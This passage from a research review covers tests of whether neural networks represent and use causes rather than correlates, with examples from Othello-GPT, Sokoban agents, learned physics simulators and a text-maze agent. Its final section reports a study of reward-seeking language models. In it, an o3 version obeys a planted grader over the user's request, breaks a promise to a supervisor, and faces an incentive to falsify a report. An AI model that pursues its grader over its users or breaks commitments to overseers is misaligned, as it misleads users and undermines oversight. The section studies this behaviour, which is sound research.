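Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. A component that switched on only after damage would have produced a bend, but some other smooth curves could also fit the data. In GPT-2's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach followed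 the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

This explanation favours patching over ablation. If the tester patches in the opposite coin signal, the main channel contributes −6 and the counterweight +2, for a total of −4. The source run would produce the same total, so the normalised patching effect is 1. The counterweight causes an error only if the tester wants the channel's direct contribution. Redundant copies remain a problem for patching, because the unpatched copy still carries the old position.

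### Calibration on known answers

A tester can measure how often a method errs by running it on networks for which the correct answer is already known. The easiest to obtain is an untrained network with the same architecture. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of locating variables in language models, reported effects from DAS even in newly initialised models. If the complete procedure, including training the alignment, gives a coin effect of 0.2 in an untrained agent, then 0.2 in the trained agent is no evidence that it follows the coin. This baseline describes a network as a whole, so it can't replace whole-state patching at a particular site.

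For the corridor, training agents on purpose to follow one object would be more informative. The tester could choose the coin's end and the lamp's end independently throughout training, reward ten agents for reaching the coin and ten for reaching the lamp, and confirm from their walks that they learned to do so. Suppose the test then gives coin effects of 0.85 to 1 for the first group and 0 to 0.2 for the second. An agent with a coin effect of 0.15 looks like a lamp-follower, while one with 0.5 resembles neither group. This calibration may be too optimistic, because an agent that saw the objects together in 95% of episodes might keep their signals less separate. For a closer match, the tester could train some lamp-followers on ordinary episodes and keep those that still choose the lamp when the two objects are apart.

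A third option is to build the network around a known algorithm. Tracr, a compiler, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, so the tester knows where each variable is. But compiled weights can differ greatly from trained weights. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 transformers meant to be more realistic, each trained until intervening on its parts has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding parts of a chosen algorithm. ACDC, a circuit-finding method, identified the true circuits in these networks much better than a method based on learned masks, and about as well as a faster gradient-based method. The networks assign variables to whole components such as attention heads, so they do not yet test whether DAS finds the right subspace.

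The MIB benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes tests of that kind on ordinary language models. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, it mostly scores methods by how often an edited model gives the answer that a causal model predicts, and it includes whole-state patching as a baseline. The baseline fails completely, as it should, on pairs that require one attribute to change while others stay the same. In the corridor, the equivalent is a source with both objects on the left and a prediction that only the coin moves. Such pairs test whether a method can separate two variables, but they don't provide a known answer about where an ordinary model stores them, so a good MIB score is weaker confirmation than recovering a circuit that somebody built.

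### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested an intervention by checking whether it repaired a classifier that had learned a correlate. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), they trained a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so profession and gender were perfectly correlated. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

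They used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations into features that a person could interpret, and identified 67 that contributed to the classifier's answers. They then read examples of text that activated each feature, judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. This method, which they call SHIFT, needs no labelled examples that break the correlation between profession and gender. Nobody has to name the correlate beforehand, but someone does have to recognise which features are irrelevant when they see them.

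The table gives results on the crossed test set, in per cent. The second column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The third shows its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
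| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the crossed data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After the edit and retraining, it was about as accurate as one trained on crossed data, though slightly less accurate for its weakest group. Removing single neurons was much less effective, even when labels guided the choice of neurons. Setting features to zero may well have produced unnatural states, but this matters less here than in a patching experiment because the evidence is the classifier's accuracy on real crossed inputs. The main limitation is that the experiment covers only one pair of professions in one very small model.

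Later work used the same task to compare tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports better results with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, but it replaced human judgement with a search that used labelled crossed data. *SAEBench* (2025) automates the procedure to score how well an autoencoder separates concepts such as gender and profession, and adds a second dataset of Amazon reviews. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) selects the features by a different method, again with a manual search for those related to gender. Its accuracy was similar to or slightly better than that of Marks and colleagues, and the gender figure stayed near 50%.

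*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) changes the training instead of editing the network afterwards. It uses invariant risk minimisation, which trains a classifier to work well on several training sets at once. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of biographies in one training set and 80% in the other. The test set reversed the correlation completely. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ordinary training to 78.8%. The method needs the strength of the correlation to differ between training sets, so it could not have worked on the biographies that Marks and colleagues used, where the correlation was perfect.

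## What the tests have found in game-playing networks and learned simulators

Games and simulated physics suit these tests because the experimenter knows the rules and can calculate the true state of the environment at every step. Most of the studies below test whether a network represents that state and whether the network uses it. Fewer test whether the network has learned how one thing affects another. Only two, both about learned simulators, deliberately separate a cause from something that correlated with it in the data.

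### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "A4". The model was given neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a version on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

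Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the random network.

The linear probes failed because their labels were black and white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. With these labels, linear probes on the second-to-last layer classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.8% for black and white. To get a disc's colour, a probe has to multiply "mine or yours" by whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

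To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one square changed. They edited a middle layer and every later layer, because later layers otherwise restore part of the old board from earlier moves. They then compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's top N choices and counted wrong inclusions and omissions. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, adding the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, and got an average of 0.10 errors. When they added the direction for "empty" to remove a disc, the average was 0.02.

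Half of Li and colleagues' 2,000 test cases were boards that no legal game can reach, and the edits worked there too, with 0.06 errors against a baseline of 2.59. Legal play makes the squares depend on one another, so a network that guessed one part of the board from another might do well on ordinary positions and fail on impossible ones. Testing impossible boards breaks some of these correlations, but it requires editing activations because no sequence of legal moves produces such boards.

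### Many local rules

The network seems to use its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves, but also to have shortcuts that bypass it. If it always worked out the board first, the board should be readable in an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game the legal moves are sometimes readable in an earlier layer than the board, and that this happens more often towards the end. By then there are few empty squares and many of them are legal moves, so simple cues may be enough. Yet editing the internal board in 1,000 endgames still changed the predicted moves to match, with an average of 0.112 errors.

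In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a small decision tree for each neuron to predict that neuron's activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs that had just changed colour. In layer 5, trees that asked at most four questions explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect that a particular line of discs makes a particular square legal. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation.

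They also tested whether each neuron did the specific job that its tree described. For every playable square, they chose two patterns that each make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They then set the neurons for the diagonal to zero, both in positions with only the diagonal pattern and in positions with only the row pattern. Outside the squares nearest the centre, where the results were weaker, the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the diagonal positions and 7.9% of the row positions. This is close to a crossed design, since each pattern occurs without the other, but both patterns are reasons for a move to be legal, so neither is a mere correlate. In most of the diagonal positions, the probability stayed at or above a tenth of its original value, so other parts of the network must also detect the pattern.

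Othello-GPT is a single small network, but larger ones have produced similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models produced two moves in a row, their error rates were 2.8% to 6.2%. If the second move had been as reliable as the first, the error rate would have been below 0.2%.

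Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely align the internal states of different models, which they consider stronger evidence than probes provide that the models learned to represent the board. But these states came from the final layer, just before the output, where models that predict the same legal moves must all encode those moves. The alignment may therefore reflect the moves more than the board.

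### What the network uses when it learns something new

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for a world model without looking inside the network. They retrain it on a few examples of an invented task and observe how it generalises. Because many rules fit so few examples, how it generalises reflects its own tendencies, or inductive bias. If it has learned that two inputs describe the same state of the world, it should treat them alike in any new task that depends on that state.

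The inductive-bias probe repeats this with many invented tasks. When there is a finite number of states and the answers are 0 or 1, it uses two measures:

- respecting state = P(same answer | same state)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

In the corridor, a tester could retrain a network to answer 1 if the coin is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, using a few images in which the lamp is at the coin's end. The position of either object predicts the correct answer in these examples. On crossed images, a network that relies on the coin scores 1 on both measures, and one that relies on the lamp scores 0.5 on both. On ordinary images, the network that relies on the lamp would score 0.905 on both, so this test needs crossed inputs as much as a probe does.

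Vafa and colleagues assigned a random 0 or 1 to every Othello board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing between boards. The same architecture starting from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not helped. All the networks they tried tended to give the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves. When they retrained a network to reconstruct the board, its incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

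The random labels make this a severe test. A network that represents all 64 squares might give similar answers for boards that differ in only one square, which would lower its score. Boards with the same legal moves may also have more squares in common, and that overall similarity could explain the grouping. A tester could control for this by comparing only pairs of boards that differ in the same number of squares.

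### Does a collection of rules count as a world model?

Vafa and colleagues connect their result with earlier work that describes such networks as "bags of heuristics" rather than coherent world models. In Othello, however, the rules themselves are local. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs separates the empty square from one of the player's own discs. There are 960 such patterns across all playable squares, directions and line lengths. A network with one accurate detector for each pattern would implement the rule exactly, and a single layer of Othello-GPT has more than twice that many neurons.

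Being a collection of rules therefore doesn't by itself make a world model poor. Othello-GPT's representation of the board meets the definition of a causal world model that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025, because a simple function can read it from the activations and it affects the output. Stricter definitions also require a model of how one state leads to the next. Singh and colleagues cite a neuron that could be part of such a model. It responds when a disc has just been placed on A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied, and it updates the ownership of the discs in that row.

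The changes the collection can handle matter more than its label. It copes with unseen openings and with single-square edits to impossible boards. It may cope less well with tasks that need more than a list of legal moves, such as deciding which colour has more discs. Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better scores on their probe learned such tasks more easily.

### Plans in Sokoban

Othello-GPT predicts moves but has no goal of its own. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studies a Sokoban agent trained without an explicit model of the game. Its network keeps 32 activations per layer for each square of the grid and updates them several times before every move.

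The researchers trained linear probes on these activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The labels were filled in after each episode, based on what the agent went on to do. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw grid. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate, which would be expected if the network was still refining them.

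To test whether the agent used these plans, they tried to make it take the longer of two routes by adding the probes' vectors to its activations. They added the vector for "never" on the short route and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often this worked, in per cent, with vectors from untrained probes for comparison.

| Layer | Agent's route: trained / random vectors | Box's route: trained / random vectors |
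|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 / 33.7 | 56.2 / 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 / 29.8 | 72.7 / 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 / 27.8 | 80.6 / 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between sets. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. But the trained vectors worked much better, so the agent uses the plan that the probes found.

### A learned rule for what a push does

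Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design constructs its plans. They found that single channels hold the plan, so it can be read without a probe. If a channel for "right" is active at a square, a box on that square will later move right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are path channels of this kind. When the researchers stopped these 59 from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 points, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3.

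Editing the channels also controlled the agent better than editing along probe directions. Edits to the box channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits along a probe direction. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

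The connections between path channels extend the plan step by step. If the "right" channel is active where a box stands, a small grid of weights called a kernel activates that channel one square further on. Other kernels work backwards from the targets, so a path can grow from both ends until the two parts meet. Separate kernels add turns by activating the channel for a different direction on the square where the box would land. Walls contribute negative activations, which the same kernels spread back along the path until it disappears and another route can replace it. The channels of competing routes suppress each other, leaving the route with the stronger activation.

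These kernels come closer to causal knowledge than a decoded state does. A decoded state describes how things are, such as which square the box is on, while a kernel for "right" encodes the effect of an intervention: where the box would be if the agent pushed it right. The kernel also applies to pushes that the agent considers but never makes, and the same weights work on every square of every level. *General agents contain world models* infers transition rules from an agent's choices, whereas here researchers could find part of such a rule in the weights.

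The turning kernels continue a box's path from the square where it lands even when its direction changes, which is evidence that the kernels have learned more than the tendency of boxes to travel in straight lines. But the straight kernels are stronger than the turning ones, so the network has learned that tendency too.

The knowledge is also limited to the agent's own actions. The kernels don't predict what would happen if somebody moved a target by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that the network has learned part of a transition model. They analysed one network in detail and found the same kinds of kernel in four others.

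Taufeeque and colleagues also found a small difference between what the training rewarded and what the network computes. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so shorter paths score higher. Yet activations in the path channels do not get weaker as a path gets longer. The network tends to choose whichever path connects to the target first, which is usually the shorter one. The researchers used this tendency to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

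### IRIS and DIAMOND

Some agents train inside a learned simulator, a network that predicts what they will see next. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two such simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each image into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, and DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise.

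Zhang scored the probes by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, linear probes reached 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. Probes on the raw pixels and on an untrained network did worse than guessing the average, so the trained simulators make the ball easier to locate. Probes on the pixels were already almost perfect for the paddle and the score, so success on these inside the simulators is little evidence of what the simulators learned. In IRIS, probes on the component that turns images into symbols already reached 0.83 for the ball, so the transformer that predicts the game's dynamics added very little.

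In Pong, the probes predicted the ball's position with an R² of at least 0.95. Zhang suggests that the simpler picture makes the ball easier to locate. But a probe could also predict the ball's height well by locating the opponent's paddle, the same correlate that Pong-playing agents relied on. Testing the probes on recordings in which the paddle had stopped following the ball would show whether they rely on it too.

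Zhang also pushed IRIS's internal state along the probe directions and found that larger pushes changed its predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. This is weak evidence that IRIS uses those directions, because a larger push in almost any direction would probably change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also counts every change in the prediction, including changes that don't affect the ball's predicted position.

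### When an action stands in for the past

A simulator is useful for planning only if its predictions respond correctly to the agent's actions. The usual check is to replace the actions with others and see whether the predictions get worse. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) shows that this check can indicate an effect where none exists.

Suppose the corridor has a button, and the lamp shows whether somebody pressed it two steps ago. In 90% of steps, the person at the button repeats what they did in the step before. A simulator with no record of earlier presses receives only the latest one, which comes too late to affect the lamp's next state. It can still predict that state correctly 90% of the time, because the latest press is usually the same as the one before it. If a tester substitutes random presses, the simulator's accuracy falls to 50%, and in its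 predictions the latest press appears to control the lamp.

The tester can fix this by drawing the replacement in the same way the real action arose. If a new press repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, it carries the same information about the past as the original, and accuracy stays at 90%. In a small simulated world where actions had no effect, replacement checks wrongly found an effect in 64% to 100% of test episodes. Drawing each action according to its overall frequency gave this false result in at least 98%. When Xu and colleagues drew replacements using everything that had influenced the original actions, the main version of their test made no such mistakes.

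The method can also miss real effects. All the pixels in an image share the same action, so adding up the evidence over thousands of pixels also adds up any small error they have in common. In 96 tests on DIAMOND in which the actions mattered, the simple sum never detected an effect, while a combination of several scaled-down versions of the sum detected one every time. With a similar combination, IRIS reached the researchers' standard for reliable detection in 24 of 26 games. These simulators therefore respond to actions, although the test does not show whether they respond correctly.

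### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

A simulator can predict very well without learning the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on planet positions from ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

They then applied the inductive-bias probe with 100 invented tasks. In each, the correct answer was a linear function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which under Newton's laws determine the next position. They compared the transformer's generalisation with that of a model given these quantities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

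Next they retrained it to output the gravitational force on a planet, for which Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the remaining predictions were poor. They also retrained it on 10,000 other systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given data, to describe its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the model that had been given the true state.

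Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the errors have no pattern, so five strange formulas need not mean that the network encodes five strange laws. The task may also require information that the network barely receives. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. The mass could be inferred from the sun's slight wobble, but the positions are rounded to about 0.014 of the Earth-sun distance, and even Jupiter shifts the sun by only about 0.005 of that distance. A network could therefore encode how gravity accelerates planets and still predict the wrong forces.

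This objection is weaker for our solar system, where the masses are fixed and the force always points towards the sun. The transformer's failure there is better evidence that it predicts orbits without a reusable representation of force. Such a network might fail to predict what would happen if the sun's mass doubled.

### One edit, twelve steps

Liu and Chen trained a simulator of two colliding discs on ordinary recordings and on versions in which one component of a disc's velocity suddenly changed. They then edited the simulator's internal state, which has 192 numbers, once and let it run by itself for twelve steps. They wanted to see whether it followed the future that the edit should cause, not just whether its next prediction changed.

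The procedure has four steps:

1. Show the simulator the same history with and without a change in velocity, and record the difference between the two internal states. Repeat this for 1,024 cases.
2. Find the few directions that best summarise these differences.
3. Fit a linear formula that calculates how far to move along each direction, given the current positions and velocities and the desired change.
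4. In a new case, apply the calculated edit once and let the simulator continue without further input.

Edits along one or two directions failed. At least four directions were needed, which Liu and Chen call a rank-4 edit. They then applied the same procedure, unchanged, to three newly trained simulators. They required at least 80% of the predicted futures to pass, both in cases without contact and in cases where the discs collided and the edit had a substantial effect. Two simulators met this standard. The third met it in the collision cases but reached only 71% without contact. Random edits of the same size and edits to the wrong disc did not produce the intended future.

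The success with collisions is evidence that the simulator has learned some of the effects of velocity, and not just a way to report it. The edit specifies only a new velocity, so the simulator has to compute where the disc goes and how that changes the collision. But the four directions do not show that the simulator's state consists of four variables. After a single step, less than 3% of the edit's influence remained within those directions, and the rest had spread through the other dimensions.

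Edits to a disc's position show why the comparisons are necessary. When Liu and Chen shifted the position by 0.05 to 0.20 units, the predicted future passed the basic accuracy test in all three simulators. It also passed with no edit and with a random edit, perhaps because the shifts were too small to change the future much. Edits aimed at the wrong disc were not reliably worse, so the result does not show that the intended edit changed only the position.

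Liu and Chen trained the simulator with sudden changes in velocity, so its success doesn't show what a simulator can learn from ordinary recordings alone. They also trained versions on only those recordings. When both velocity components of a disc were changed, 88.1% of the futures these versions predicted passed, compared with 95.7% for the versions trained with single changes. They did not test the rank-4 edit on the versions trained only on recordings.

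### Training on the difference an action makes

Nothing in ordinary prediction training separates what an action caused from what happened at the same time. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, address this by saving the complete state of a physical simulator and running it twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is the same, including the random numbers. The learned simulator trains to predict the difference between the two futures,

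Δz = z(action) − z(no action),

where z is its internal description of the scene. In the corridor, the tester could restart the same episode and have the agent walk right in one run and stand still in the other. The lamp stays where it is in both runs, so it contributes nothing to the difference.

One experiment directly tests whether a learned simulator relies on a correlate. The simulator must identify which of four objects the action affects directly. The objects are arranged in a ring, each affecting the next, and the data also include three irrelevant variables. These variables have a correlation of 0.95 with the action in the training data, and the correlation is reversed in the test data.

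One version of the simulator, which could let the action enter through only one variable, chose an irrelevant variable in every test case. Training it to predict the difference between the two futures did not help, because it could pass the effect on from any variable. Resani and Shi then added a loss that rewards the simulator for choosing the variable that changes first, and this version found the right object in 99.95% of cases. They also changed a setting that sharpens the simulator's choice, but did not test that change separately.

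The model with the smallest prediction errors had no mechanism for choosing where the action enters, so low error would not have identified the successful version. Getting the causes right could even reduce accuracy. When Resani and Shi also trained the simulator on the order in which the objects responded, it recovered exactly the four connections of the ring in three separate training runs, but its predictions of the action's direct effect became less accurate.

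Experiments with images compared training on the difference between paired runs with training on the same runs as separate examples. In one model, training on the difference reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% when measured in the model's internal description and by 13.5% when measured in the physical world. Simulators trained this way from scratch predicted ordinary futures less well, but adding the method to an already trained simulator avoided this problem.

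The method needs an environment that can restart from exactly the same state, which rules out most recordings of the real world. A simulator trained this way also learns only the effects of the actions in the paired runs. To learn that the lamp does not control the coin, it would need a pair of runs in which somebody moved the lamp.

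## What the tests have found in language models and reward models

A game sets the objective for the agent playing it, but a language model gets its objective from at least two sources. The prompt describes what the user wants, and training has already rewarded some kinds of answer over others. The grader in training could be a set of unit tests, another model or a person.

This makes it harder to tell the cause from the correlate. If the objective is the training reward, the grader's criteria are the cause, because changing them changes the reward, and what the user wants matters only as far as the grader measures it. If the objective is to do what the user wants, the grader's criteria are a correlate that usually matched what the user wanted during training. A model that pursues its grader's approval may have correctly identified what causes its reward and still fail its users. A tester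 therefore has to decide which objective the test is about before running it.

The tester also has to write crossed inputs in words. This is easy for the corridor, because choosing "left" or "right" independently for each object in "the coin is at the left end and the lamp is lit at the right end" gives all four cells. The tool-use study did something similar by adding irrelevant tags to questions. Varying the preferences a model attributes to its grader is much harder, because a sentence about graders in the prompt may itself change the answer.

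### A text maze with a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies behavioural tests, probes and patching to one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The model receives a whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It reasons in writing before each move. The grids range from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls.

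The model chose worse moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the goal. The model showed no sign of a tendency like the maze network's to head for the top right-hand corner.

The researchers then added a key as a possible correlate. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, so these detours made up about 2% of all moves. The 75% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some mistaken moves would go towards that square even if it were empty.

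In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without the key. To measure how much the key affected the model's choice of route, one would also need to know how often the model took that route when the key was absent.

The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. But the prompt also explained how keys and doors work, and stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening a door. The attraction to keys could come from that explanation instead of training. Repeating the test without the explanation would help to separate the two.

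The researchers probed activations recorded at the last three positions of the prompt, before the model began to reason. Each probe took an activation and the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was on that square. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11 × 11 grids, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

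The setup of the probe's task could also explain the low linear score. Suppose a model's activations hold one number for the coin in the corridor, +1 for right and −1 for left, and the probe also receives a second number for the end it has to judge, coded the same way. The coin is at that end if the product of the two numbers is +1. As in the earlier multiplication example, a linear probe would score 50%, even though the encoding is simple. Training a linear probe to predict the goal's row and column from the activations alone would be a fairer test.

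In the decoded maps, the probe usually labelled the goal's square correctly but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest grids. After the model had finished reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate decoder for the model's plans improved from 41.5% to 66.5% at predicting the next move. The model may keep a rough map until it has chosen a move and then retain mainly the move.

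To test whether the model uses this map to choose its moves, the researchers calculated the best moves on each decoded map. The model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps 82.5% of the time and on the true grids about 87% of the time, so the decoded maps predicted its moves slightly less well.

Most moves are optimal on both maps, so the informative moves are those optimal on only one. The study's averages imply that in 15 × 15 grids, about 13% of moves were optimal only on the decoded map and about 13% only on the true one. In 7 × 7 grids, the figures were about 1% and 9%.

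On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid were correct on the decoded map. This fits the idea that the model acts sensibly on a slightly wrong map. But many of the same moves might also be correct on a copy of the true grid with random errors of the same size, so the figure is weak evidence without that comparison.

Patching also failed to link the map to the moves. The researchers made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal move, and kept only pairs in which the model chose well on both grids. They patched the text of the grid, the changed squares alone, or the positions just before or just after the reasoning. In 456 attempts, patching any one of three layers never changed the move. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid's symbols or at the position just before the answer. As a control,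 they patched between grids with the same best move, and the move stayed the same in all 144 cases.

Overwriting every layer at the grid's symbols is close to showing the model a different grid, so this result mainly confirms that the model reads the grid. Overwriting every layer just before the answer could simply supply the other run's decision. Neither result shows that the model uses the map that the probe found at the end of the prompt, which it might never need because it can look back at the grid while it reasons. The researchers also counted only changed moves, which can miss smaller shifts in the logits. They describe the causal link between the representations and the behaviour as an open question.

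### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study reward-seeking, in which a model pursues what its grader rewards instead of what its developers intended. They compare such a model to the agent that ran past the coin. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

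The obvious test is to describe a conflict in the prompt between the user's request and what a grader rewards. The researchers asked a version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, for a random odd number, but added a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. But models can recognise such a conflict as a test. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, did so and sided with the user. It may favour users, or it may have expected the real grader to reward siding with them.

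The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), therefore changes the model's beliefs through training. Its method, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that present some claim as fact. In one set, OpenAI's graders might reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while in another, users prefer ordinary loops. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, because the trained model might just copy that behavior.

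In early experiments, the researchers gave each model a belief about only one party, and its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party that was. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law required list comprehensions. It used them, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law. The researchers call this belief transfer. A model could therefore follow its grader's taste because it infers that users share that taste.

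They solved this by training two copies of the model with opposite beliefs, so that the grader and the other party always disagree. In the corridor, with the coin and lamp at opposite ends, the share of walks to the lamp would be:

| The model follows | Copy 1: grader rewards the lamp, user wants the coin | Copy 2: grader rewards the coin, user wants the lamp | Grader gap (copy 1 minus copy 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
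| the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| the user | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| neither, and always walks to the lamp | 100% | 100% | 0 |

This is a crossed-input test made through beliefs. Both copies receive the same prompts, and the experimenter varies what they have learned about the two parties. However, the parties always disagree, so the gap has the same limitation as any test that uses only conflicting inputs. Suppose the grader's preference shifts the log-odds of a choice by g in its favour, and the user's preference shifts them by u. The gap between the copies is then

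(g − u) − (u − g) = 2(g − u).

A model with g = 1.5 and u = 0.5 has the same gap as one with g = 1 and u = 0.

The researchers use log-odds for the same reason that patching studies use logit differences, because percentages hide changes near 0% and 100%.

They applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a weak comparison, a fictional European law. Each stage needed 36 finetuned copies, one for each combination of three coding-style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three parties grew during training. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little.

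The grader's influence seems to have grown relative to the rest. If later versions had only learned more from the documents or become more obedient in general, the other gaps should have grown too. The increase was clear in short Python tasks and in a task involving a promise, but the evidence was mixed in two of the other main evaluations.

A second experiment made honesty conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and leaders who wanted honesty, while the other's described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

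| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would have shown the reverse pattern. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before finetuning, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The model may already have expected graders to reward finished work. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model had an incentive to falsify a report.

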